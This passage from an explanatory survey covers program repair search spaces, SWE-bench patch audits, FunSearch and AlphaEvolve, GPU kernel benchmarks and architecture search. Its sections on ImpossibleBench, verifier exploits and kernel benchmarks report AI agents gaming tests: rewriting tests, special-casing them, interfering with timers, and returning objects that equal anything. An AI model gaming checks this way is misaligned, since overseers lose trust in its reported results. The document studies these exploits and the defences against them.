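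The drop from 18 to 2 came from patches that did pass the tests. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting some code or inserting a single `return` or exit. Often the failing test was the only one that used a feature, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. One libtiff bug was a badly written check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

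Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can do little except remove functionality. It produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, so GenProg's richer language gave it no advantage on these defects. The researchers' group was developing two competitors to GenProg, SPR and Prophet, but they supplied a test that exposed the fault in each incorrect GenProg patch.

They also added these tests to the suites and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It found 13 new patches, all incorrect. When they added two more tests, it found none, probably because its language could not express most of the correct repairs. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's contained only 3 of those patches.

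### Larger search spaces, fewer repairs

A richer patch language therefore looks necessary. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, measured the effect of giving one to SPR and Prophet. They used 69 of the 105 defects, excluding the other 36 because they were deliberate changes to what the programs did.

Long and Rinard varied the search space of two repair tools in three ways. The tools could edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, could use simple or richer conditions, and could replace a value with another value or a short expression. This gave 16 search spaces per defect, or 1,104 in all. For 45 defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran both tools on the other 24 defects in every space, for up to 12 hours each time.

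The baseline space, with 200 statements and no extensions, contained correct patches for 19 defects. The largest contained them for all 24. But a tool that stops at the first plausible patch succeeds only if that patch is correct. Adding Long and Rinard's figures for php to those for the other programs gives these results for Prophet:

| Search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch came first | Wrong patch came first | No plausible patch in 12 hours |
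|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 200 statements (baseline) | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| 200, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 2,000, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Going from 100 to 200 statements increased the number of correct repairs, but most further growth reduced it. SPR showed the same pattern, with 9 correct repairs at 100 statements, 11 at the baseline and 7 in the largest space.

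Long and Rinard give two reasons. One is testing time. The largest space held over 12 times as many patch templates as the baseline, and Prophet ran out of time on 7 defects that had a correct patch in the space. The other is blocking, in which the tool finds a plausible but wrong patch before the correct one. Wrong patches blocked correct ones for 4 defects in the baseline and 11 in the largest space.

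The third row of the table shows the effect of blocking alone. At 200 statements, the richer conditions made no additional defects repairable and caused no additional timeouts, yet Prophet lost four correct repairs. SPR's total did not change, so the loss depends on the order in which a tool tries its patches.

Weak tests make blocking likely. In the baseline space, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for the programs other than php, and 7 of them were correct. With richer conditions it found 10,968, and 6 were correct. None of these programs had more than 773 tests. Php had 8,471, and in the baseline space Prophet found 285 plausible patches for it, 18 of them correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's stronger tests. Search time was still a problem for php, which accounted for five of Prophet's seven timeouts in the largest space.

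### What ranking changes

If a tool tries patches in random order, each plausible patch is equally likely to come first. With one correct patch among 500 plausible ones, the first accepted patch has a 0.2% chance of being correct. Someone who reads the first ten has a 2% chance of seeing the correct one. A richer language improves these odds only if it increases the number of correct patches by a larger factor than the number of plausible ones. In the shop example, the number of plausible patches grew by the larger factor, and the chance fell from 5% to under 0.5%.

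Every plausible patch passes all the tests, so a repair tool needs another way to rank them. SPR uses hand-written rules, such as trying changes to existing conditions first. Prophet learns from patches that human developers wrote. It records features of how each patch changes the code and how the nearby code uses the affected values, then estimates each candidate's probability of being correct and tries the most likely first.

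Such a ranking has to be very good. Suppose the correct patch has a 99.86% chance of ranking above any given wrong one, independently of the others. Among 500 plausible patches, it comes first about half the time, compared with 0.2% if one were picked at random. If a richer language raises the number of plausible patches to 2,000, the same ranking puts the correct patch first only about 6% of the time.

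Long and Rinard measured the benefit of ranking by considering a developer who reads up to ten plausible patches per defect and stops at a correct one. In the baseline space, the developer would find correct patches for 5 defects in the programs other than php with Prophet's order, and for about 2 with a random order of the same patches. For php, the figures were 11 and about 10. Ranking thus helped most where the tests were weak. In Whigham's terms, ranking is a search bias because it removes no wrong patches from the language.

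### Banning known bad edits

A designer can also remove particular kinds of edit from a rich language. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, read through the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced and looked for features that the wrong ones shared and the correct ones almost never had. They turned these into seven bans, which they call anti-patterns. A patch may not:

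- delete a `return`, an exit, an assertion or an error call
- delete an `if`, a `switch` or a loop
- delete the only statement in a block
- delete an assignment to a variable that a following `if` tests
- delete the update of a loop counter
- insert an early `return` or `goto`
- add a condition that is always true or always false

The bans cut the number of candidates by about 40% for GenProg and 28% for SPR. When a tool found the same patch with and without them, it found it 1.4 times as fast (GenProg) or 1.7 times as fast (SPR) with the bans in place. The effect on correctness was much smaller:

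| | Correct patches | Plausible but wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 3 | 73 |
| GenProg with bans | 2 | 70 |
| SPR | 12 | 59 |
| SPR with bans | 13 | 57 |

Banning certain edits made GenProg lose a correct repair, because the right fix for one php bug was to delete an `if` statement. On another php bug, SPR's original patch had inserted an early `return` just before a call that reports an error, and this patch blocked the search from reaching the correct one. SPR found the correct patch once that edit was banned.

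With the bans in place, SPR returned the same patch as before for 42 of its 71 defects, and GenProg did so for 26 of its 76. For most of the others, the search found a different wrong patch. The new patches were often less harmful, and GenProg's removed less functionality in 19 cases. More of them also changed the same line as the human fix, which could help a developer find the bug. But Tan and colleagues derived the bans partly from defects they also used in the evaluation. On a separate set of bugs, neither tool found a correct patch, with or without the bans.

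Tan and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that stopped GenProg from deleting anything. GenProg then sometimes inserted an early `return`, which skipped the same code. Later researchers applied the idea to Java, and *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports that the bans reduced the number of plausible patches from 67 to 29 across 14 bugs.

### Language models and SWE-bench

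A language model that repairs software has almost no fixed patch language. It can write any text into any file its surrounding software lets it edit, much like the systems that evolve code to solve mathematical problems. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The model receives a problem description and a copy of the project, and the evaluator runs tests associated with the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged sound.

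In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) connect Long and Rinard's result to sampling patches from a model. Sampling more patches, they note, gives more chances to find a valid fix but also more chances to find a patch that exploits incomplete tests. They caution that the ratios measured for the older tools do not carry over.

A much larger share of plausible patches now seems to be correct. GenProg found plausible patches for 18 defects but correct ones for only 2 of them. In audits of language-model patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, roughly 10% to 20% were wrong. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a likely explanation is that models trained on a great deal of human code tend to write patches like those a person would write. This would serve the same purpose as Prophet's ranking but draw on much more knowledge.

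*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an early audit of 251 patches from a GPT-4-based agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three later tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed.

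They then used a language model to write tests that would separate each patch from the human fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A difference is not always an error. They inspected 77 of these differing patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong, 4 were correct and 51 were unclear. Extrapolating from the certain errors, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

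One of the wrong patches closely resembles GenProg's. The mathematics library SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The model's patch skipped the check in that mode. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, probed the tests more aggressively by having language models write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth.

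Stricter tests can also reject good patches. One new test rejects 25 patches because they do not convert a database password to text before using it. The human fix converts it, but the original tests used only text passwords, and some developers might consider it enough to handle those. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that required the details of the human fix, but a language model did much of that checking too. Their 19.8% is best read as a high estimate, and Wang and colleagues' 11% as a more cautious one for earlier tools.

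The original tests already reject some working solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions, according to the post's Chinese edition, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026). *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 117 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for tests that require more than the task description does. The share rises from 13% of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes to 58% of those that would take over an hour.

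An over-specific test, like an over-narrow encoding, excludes solutions that the designer would have accepted. It also gives an agent a reason to copy arbitrary details that the task doesn't require, if the agent can see the test or keep resubmitting until it passes.

Harder benchmarks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often in a sample from SWE-Bench Pro as in its easier predecessor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and describes a similar audit of that benchmark for flawed tasks.

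### Restricting access to the tests

An agent whose edits are unrestricted can also change the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents tasks with no honest solution to measure how often they exploit tests. It alters the tests in SWE-bench Verified and in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, to contradict the task description. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The instructions tell agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test is flawed, and not to modify the tests, so any pass counts as an exploit.

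GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered answer. These models are now more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the exploits show what a restriction has to cover. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls and gave a different answer the second time. One GPT-5 patch created an object that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory answers.

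Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on SWE-bench tasks. With full access, agents could read and change the tests. Read-only access prevented changes, which helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that had mainly exploited the tests by changing them. It did not stop the other exploits, which are ordinary code in ordinary files. Hiding the tests reduced exploits to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored that performance.

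Hiding the tests limits the search by removing information, not by ruling out any patch. An agent could still write code tailored to a particular test, but it would have to guess what the test was. Genuine repairs also need some of the hidden information, especially where the task description is vague.

Feedback involves a similar trade-off. Allowing several submissions and reporting which tests failed raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the exploit rate on the tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

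In one of the most effective changes, Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run early by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a human. Normally, agents had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, even after noticing that the tests were wrong. On the tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. No patch could have been an acceptable answer to the tasks with conflicting tests, so the agents needed a way to return something else.

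## What changes when the search can write arbitrary code?

Besides repairing software, a language model can write new programs inside an evolutionary loop, without being limited to a patch language, grammar or list of primitives. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that works this way and has improved on the best known answers to open mathematical problems.

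In FunSearch, a language model replaces mutation and crossover. Each prompt contains two earlier programs, ordered by score, and the model writes another. An evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, runs too long or produces an invalid output. The remaining programs go into a database that supplies examples for later prompts. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

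Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a skeleton, a program complete except for one important function, and evolved only that function. This gave much better results than letting the model write the whole program.

### The cap set problem

The cap set problem concerns vectors of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors form a line if the digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3, as with 00, 01 and 02, or 01, 10 and 22. A cap set is a collection of vectors that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. With two digits, the largest has four of the nine vectors. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six digits. With eight digits, there are 6,561 vectors and far too many possible collections to try them all.

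FunSearch evolves a priority function, which takes one vector and returns a number. A fixed routine then builds the set:

1. It computes the priority of every vector.
2. It adds the vector with the highest priority, unless that vector would complete a line with two already in the set.
3. It repeats this with the next highest until no vector can be added.

If the function gives every vector the same priority and the routine breaks ties in counting order, then with two digits the routine takes 00 and 01, rejects 02, takes 10 and 11, and rejects the rest. In general, it returns all the vectors made only of 0s and 1s, which is 256 for eight digits. FunSearch started from a constant function like this one and found a priority function that gives 512, more than in any eight-digit cap set known at the time. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

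The routine is a decoder, since it turns any priorities, even random ones, into a valid cap set. For any cap set, a function that ranks its members above all other vectors makes the routine choose all of them. The only cap sets it cannot return are those with room for another vector, and these are never the largest.

A priority function could in principle list 512 vectors one by one. But FunSearch picks shorter programs more often as examples, which favours sets with a short description. This biases the search towards regularity, much as a CPPN does.

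### Skeletons, marked blocks and evaluators

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, lets the search change much more code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolves one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. The user still supplies the evaluator and marks the blocks of code that the model may change.

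For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues used a "search mode", in which the evolved program searches for a solution instead of describing one. The program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems, uses a similar search with tighter limits.

| Search | What the designer fixes | What the model writes |
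|---|---|---|
| FunSearch on cap sets | The routine, the line check, the count, and a function that takes a vector and returns a number | The body of that function |
| AlphaEvolve in search mode | The time limit, the form of the answer and the scoring | The method of searching |
| *RadonBench* | The code outside a marked block, 1,000 calls to a supplied routine and at most 32 answers per program | Edits inside the block, but no full rewrites |

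Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Outside mathematics, Google DeepMind (2025) credits an evolved scheduling rule with recovering 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

Other groups have since built open-source systems like AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The narrower design is still in use. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) studies a problem of assigning numbers to classes, and evolves only the rule that decides which class to try first.

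### Why executable code is harder to contain

Alex Novikov, one of the FunSearch researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that asking a model for code and then running that code to judge it seems "particularly prone to reward hacking", probably more so than evolving more restricted classes of objects.

Some of the exploits that Novikov describes worked through the program's return value, which might have an unexpected type or be a degenerate structure that triggered an edge case in the scoring. Others bypassed the return value by interfering with the program's inputs or shared variables, relying on guesses about what imported libraries could do, or tampering with the stored answer that the evaluator used for comparison.

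A list of numbers can also be degenerate, but only a program can carry out operations while it is being evaluated. A program therefore has every exploit available to the object it returns, and more. This is a good reason to believe Novikov's judgement, although it rests on experience rather than a measured comparison. It also limits the cap set decoder's guarantee, because the decoder builds a valid set from any numbers the priority function returns but might not if the function altered the decoder's own data.

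For a cap set, a small program that never runs the evolved code can remove this worry. For each of the 130,816 pairs among the 512 vectors, it computes the one vector that would complete a line and checks that this vector is not in the set.

### A restriction based on evidence

The same project also benefited from narrowing its search. Mathematicians can build large cap sets by combining smaller ones according to an admissible set, a collection of vectors that serves as a recipe. Better recipes raise the lower bound on the capacity C, which describes how fast cap sets grow. The largest cap set with n digits has very roughly Cⁿ vectors. FunSearch evolved a priority function for these recipes and found an admissible set of 12-digit vectors that raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

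The researchers read the winning program and saw that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the three digits within any group always turned one member into another. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. Accepting one 12-digit vector now brought in up to 80 others, and the smaller search space made much longer vectors manageable. The search soon found a set of 15-digit vectors that raised the bound to 2.2195, and then a set of 237,984 vectors with 24 digits that raised it to 2.2202. Novikov calls this the largest improvement in 20 years.

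The first search had not required any symmetry, so the researchers found it in a result and could verify it exactly before relying on it. Guessing in advance would have meant picking one kind of symmetry out of many with little to guide them. Dick and Whigham's grammar for the ant task also came from reading earlier solutions.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that FunSearch is biased toward symmetric solutions, although they are rare, because they take less code to describe. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that the best admissible sets are symmetric. The researchers needed only the weaker hypothesis that larger symmetric sets existed, and they could test it safely because any valid set proves a bound. They may have missed better sets that lack the symmetry, and the bound is still far below the known upper limit of 2.756.

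*X-evolve* (2025), a later system, includes a hint about symmetric positions in its prompt for the cap set problem. The hint makes symmetric priority functions more likely without excluding asymmetric ones.

### Mathematicians and their verifiers

Terence Tao, a co-author of the AlphaEvolve study, reports that the system was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the team's verification code. *Math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025) describes a task in which every corner of a polygon had to have four other corners at equal distances from it. The verifier accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny error, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot.

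The researchers responded by strengthening the evaluator. Tao recommends scoring the worst case and using either exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed upper and lower limits for each number. They applied the same principle to the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path only at separate moments, so the sofa could have cut through a wall between them. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem, including a three-dimensional one.

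A strict evaluator can undervalue good solutions. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) re-examined the three-dimensional design. For the same path and grid, the evaluator certified a volume of 1.770 with loose tolerances and 1.818 with tight ones, because looser tolerances force it to discard more of the shape. The paper also reports a bug that gave a score of zero to any path containing a step without rotation, such as a straight slide. The bug did not affect the published result, but for the search it was much the same as an encoding that cannot express straight movement.

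Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, fixed an exploit partly by restricting the inputs available to the code. The ranking functions apply to a procedure that repeatedly simplifies a geometric shape. They give each stage a rank, and if the ranks keep falling in the right way, the procedure must end. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve produced functions that relied on time-dependent inputs, such as a count of the components created so far. A rank based on such a count can fall simply because another step has passed.

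Bérczi then restricted the function to a fixed list of measurements of the current shape, with no access to the history of the run or to random numbers. The evaluator also called the function twice on the same measurements and required identical answers. The final functions still use the current number of components. Bérczi considers this legitimate because real versions of the procedure also carry information about earlier steps in these components. The restriction therefore depended on mathematical judgement about which kind of memory was acceptable.

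Even with narrower inputs, the tests were incomplete. One evolved function had no violations on any of the 71 test shapes, but Bérczi later found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. The next round used 100 shapes, including the counterexamples.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) argues that once the checker is correct, the designer can leave the code that proposes candidates unrestricted. This is persuasive for mathematical objects, because a checker can examine them after the code has finished. But writing a correct checker can take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, whereas the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

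### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply matrices inside a neural network. Several benchmarks ask a model to write a kernel that gives the same output as a reference program but runs faster. A mathematician who uses an evolved program to construct an object can discard the program and check only the object, but in these benchmarks the code itself is the product, and the evaluator has to run it to measure its speed.

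*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) counted the exploits among its agents' submissions and rejected 589 of them, or 14.5%.

| Kind of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Interfering with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reusing stored results | 67 | 1.6% |
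| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

These are only the exploits that the benchmark detected. It used runtime checks and a language model that read the code. The checks strengthen the evaluator. The code review narrows the set of acceptable programs, though only after an agent has written them, much as Tan and colleagues' bans excluded certain patches.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. Its developers first had to repair the benchmark they trained it on. One fault let a kernel pass when it computed only part of the answer correctly. Besides correcting the evaluator, they restricted the kernels by rejecting any response that fell back on the reference program instead of doing the calculation itself.

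Other benchmarks limit what a kernel can reach. In *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), the kernel runs inside a real AI framework, while the timing and accuracy checks run in separate processes. The model can still write the same code, but that code can no longer tamper with the measurements. *CANN Bench* (2026) goes further and makes its rules against exploits part of the task definition. A kernel gets credit only for its own work on the target processor, so calling an existing library to do the calculation does not count. This rule excludes some fast programs that an engineer who only wanted speed might use.

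Better evaluators seem to help. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) introduced a stricter speed baseline and hidden correctness tests, then examined the 453 winning kernels that still appeared faster than the baseline. Two language models reviewed the code, and the audit confirmed six remaining exploits, or 1.3%. This figure is not comparable with the 14.5% above, because it covers only winning kernels that had already passed the stricter tests, and because the reviewers may have missed some exploits.

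### How much of the freedom the search uses

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-style systems. Ten of the 16 tasks came from programming contests, where public tests guide the search and private tests decide the final result. The private tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems examined. On one contest problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points, whereas OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606. The comparison of public and private results covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, but it shows that a program can overfit the evaluator without tampering with anything.

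On the other six tasks, which were mathematical, the late stages of a run often made little use of the freedom to write code. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure, and used an ordinary optimiser to tune their numerical constants, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this equalled or beat the best score from the whole evolutionary run. Once the search had found a good structure, a list of numbers would often have been enough to encode the remaining changes. A designer could stop evolving code at that point, which would also prevent new side effects.

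Adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit, but changes to a program's overall design were more likely than the average edit to raise its score. Edits that brought in an external library were the most likely to do so, although there were only 104 of these and the automatic labelling was unreliable for them. Imported libraries also appear in Novikov's list of exploits, so banning them for safety might rule out some of the most useful edits.

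## Who deserves the credit when a search finds a good neural network?

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. An architecture specifies which operations a network applies to its input and how they connect, and training then sets the numerical weights. FunSearch did better when people had written most of the program in advance. Architecture search raises a similar question about how much of a good result comes from the search itself and how much from the search space people gave it.

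In *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) divide the methods into three parts. The search space is a set of architectures, the search strategy determines which of them to try, and evaluation estimates how well a candidate will perform, usually without training it fully. How people train the final network also turned out to have a large effect on its score.

### A space of 10¹⁸ networks

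Many searches design only a small building block, called a cell, and stack copies of it. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) traces this idea to the repeated blocks in successful hand-designed networks. One of the most popular cell-based spaces comes from *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018).

A DARTS cell for images has seven nodes, each holding an array of numbers computed from the image. Two nodes are inputs, which come from the two previous cells. Each of the next four nodes takes two earlier nodes, applies one operation to each and adds the results. The last node joins these four arrays together. The cell can use seven operations:

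- a separable convolution (an economical local filter) of size 3×3 or 5×5
- a dilated version of either filter, which spreads its points over a wider area
- 3×3 max pooling or average pooling, which replaces each neighbourhood with its largest or mean value
- the identity, which copies its input.

An eighth option, "zero", means no connection and plays a part only during the search.

The first of the four middle nodes has only two earlier nodes to draw on, so there is one possible pair. The others have 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs. Each node also has 7² = 49 combinations of operations, so the number of cells is

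(1 × 49) × (3 × 49) × (6 × 49) × (10 × 49) ≈ 10⁹.

The search designs two cells, a normal one and one that halves the image's resolution. There are about 10¹⁸ possible designs, some of which describe the same network.

The designers fixed everything else. The final network has 20 cells, halves the resolution one third and two thirds of the way through, and applies every separable convolution twice. Liu and colleagues gave each node exactly two inputs to keep their results comparable with earlier papers. A node with three inputs might have worked better, but the search space excluded such nodes.

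During the search, every connection applies a weighted mixture of all eight operations. Gradient descent adjusts the mixing weights along with the network's ordinary weights, and the strongest operations form the final cell. The search took four days on one graphics processor, whereas some earlier methods had needed 2,000 processor-days or more. The resulting network had an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best of 24 random networks from the same space had an error of 3.29%, and Liu and colleagues remarked that the random network's competitive result reflected the importance of the space's design.

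### Comparisons with random choice

Picking the best of 24 networks is a weak baseline. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. In one version, they tried over 700 random networks on CIFAR-10 and stopped training the unpromising ones early. The other version used weight sharing, in which all candidates take their weights from one large set instead of each being trained from scratch. They also tested both versions on Penn Treebank, a collection of text, where a lower perplexity means better predictions of the next word.

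| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |

The Penn Treebank scores are too close to rank the methods, since a second run of random search with weight sharing scored 56.5. On CIFAR-10, six runs of that method averaged 2.92% error, so DARTS kept a small lead. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned their weight-sharing method over several attempts. Still, most of the advantage over random search that earlier papers had reported was gone. They also checked 12 architecture search papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

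Random search still selects the best of many candidates. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes it from random sampling, which draws one network and returns it without comparing it to others, so its expected result is the average of the whole space. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) used this weaker baseline, with ten runs per method. In the DARTS space, single random networks averaged 96.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.62% for DARTS and 96.86% for NAO, the best of the four search methods. On Penn Treebank, random sampling beat both DARTS and NAO. Yu and colleagues conclude that the searches do about as well as random choice, although their own statistical tests found a small but significant advantage for NAO and another method, ENAS, on CIFAR-10.

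Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, extended the comparison to eight methods and five image collections. Because the methods used different spaces and training procedures, they compared each one with eight random networks from its own space, trained in the same way. Their measure is the relative improvement,

RI = 100 × (accuracy of search − accuracy of random sampling) / accuracy of random sampling.

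| Method | Average RI over the five collections | Lowest | Highest | Collections with a negative RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGANET | 0.96% | −0.48% | 2.00% | 1 |
| PDARTS | 0.72% | 0.20% | 1.20% | 0 |
| StacNAS | 0.71% | −0.16% | 2.87% | 1 |
| MANAS | 0.50% | −0.20% | 1.48% | 1 |
| DARTS | 0.15% | −0.13% | 0.32% | 1 |
| ENAS | −0.43% | −3.44% | 0.67% | 1 |
| NAO | −0.66% | −2.05% | 0.44% | 4 |
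| CNAS | −0.87% | −2.48% | 0.74% | 4 |

Over all 40 pairs of method and collection, the average relative improvement is only 0.14%, and 13 of the results are negative. PDARTS was the only method that beat the average network on all five collections. However, this measure makes gains look small when accuracy is already high. Going from 97.0% to 97.3% is a relative improvement of 0.31%, but it removes a tenth of the errors.

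Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%, so the 10¹⁸ networks in the space seem to differ very little in quality. Even a deliberately worse set of operations, with plain convolutions as large as 11×11, lowered the average by only 0.18 points. Training the same random networks for longer, with more channels and common training techniques, raised accuracy by over three points. Much of the credit in this space therefore belongs to the people who designed the fixed skeleton and the training procedure.

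### Faulty evaluation in a narrow space

A search can fail to beat random choice because the space contains nothing much better, or because the search cannot identify the better networks. Yu and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using NASBench-101, a set of 423,624 small networks whose accuracies other researchers had already measured. The best network in the set reaches 95.06% accuracy. The best that any of three methods found over ten runs with weight sharing reached 93.33%, so the searches missed better networks that were in the space.

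Weight sharing was largely to blame, because it gave the search strategies a poor way to evaluate networks. Yu and colleagues found that on NASBench-101, the correlation between the networks' ranking under shared weights and their true ranking was only 0.195, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. When they gave two of the methods the true accuracies instead, ENAS's chance of beating random search with the same budget rose from 7% to 90%, and NAO's from 62% to 92%.

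In the DARTS space, a bad evaluator does little harm because almost any network the search returns will be about 97% accurate. This is useful to someone who needs a working image classifier, but anyone who looks only at the final accuracy will miss the evaluator's faults.

Comparing final accuracies across papers can still mislead researchers. Lindauer and Hutter recommend comparing methods only on the same dataset, search space and training code. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, conclude from results in existing studies that methods which treat architecture and weights as two linked optimisation problems, as DARTS does, generally beat those that sample architectures. That may be right, but the difference is hard to attribute to the search strategy unless the studies used the same search spaces and training code.

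### Larger and less engineered spaces

The results for random search depend on good networks being common. White and colleagues note that the best of k random networks should fall in roughly the top 100/k% of the space, so 1,000 draws should reach the top 0.1%. That is good enough in the DARTS space. But if only one network in a million is good, 1,000 draws have about a 0.1% chance of including one. They also cite studies in which random search did poorly on large, diverse spaces.

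Later experiments with a space called einspace support this reply. Einspace uses a grammar to build whole networks from fundamental operations, which makes it far more expressive than a space of cells. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, compare published einspace results with their own system, AgentNAS, in which a language model designs a smaller space for each task. These are the error rates on a text task, an image task and a task of predicting the outcome of chess games:

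| Space and search | Networks tried | Language | CIFARTile | Chesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einspace, random search | 1,000 | 12.99% | 69.10% | 38.54% |
| Einspace, evolution from human designs | 500 | 2.08% | 37.24% | 38.14% |
| AgentNAS space, random search | 160 | 0.46% | 11.28% | 33.51% |
| AgentNAS space, evolution | 160 | 0.49% | 8.48% | 31.39% |

CIFARTile has four classes, so guessing would give an error of 75% if the classes are equally common. A thousand random networks from the grammar barely improved on that, but evolution did much better. Evolution started from networks that people had designed, though, so it doesn't deserve all the credit for the difference. In the smaller space, random search and evolution performed about equally well, and each did better on three of six tasks. Jeong and colleagues add that a grammar moves the manual work from designing architectures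 to designing the grammar.

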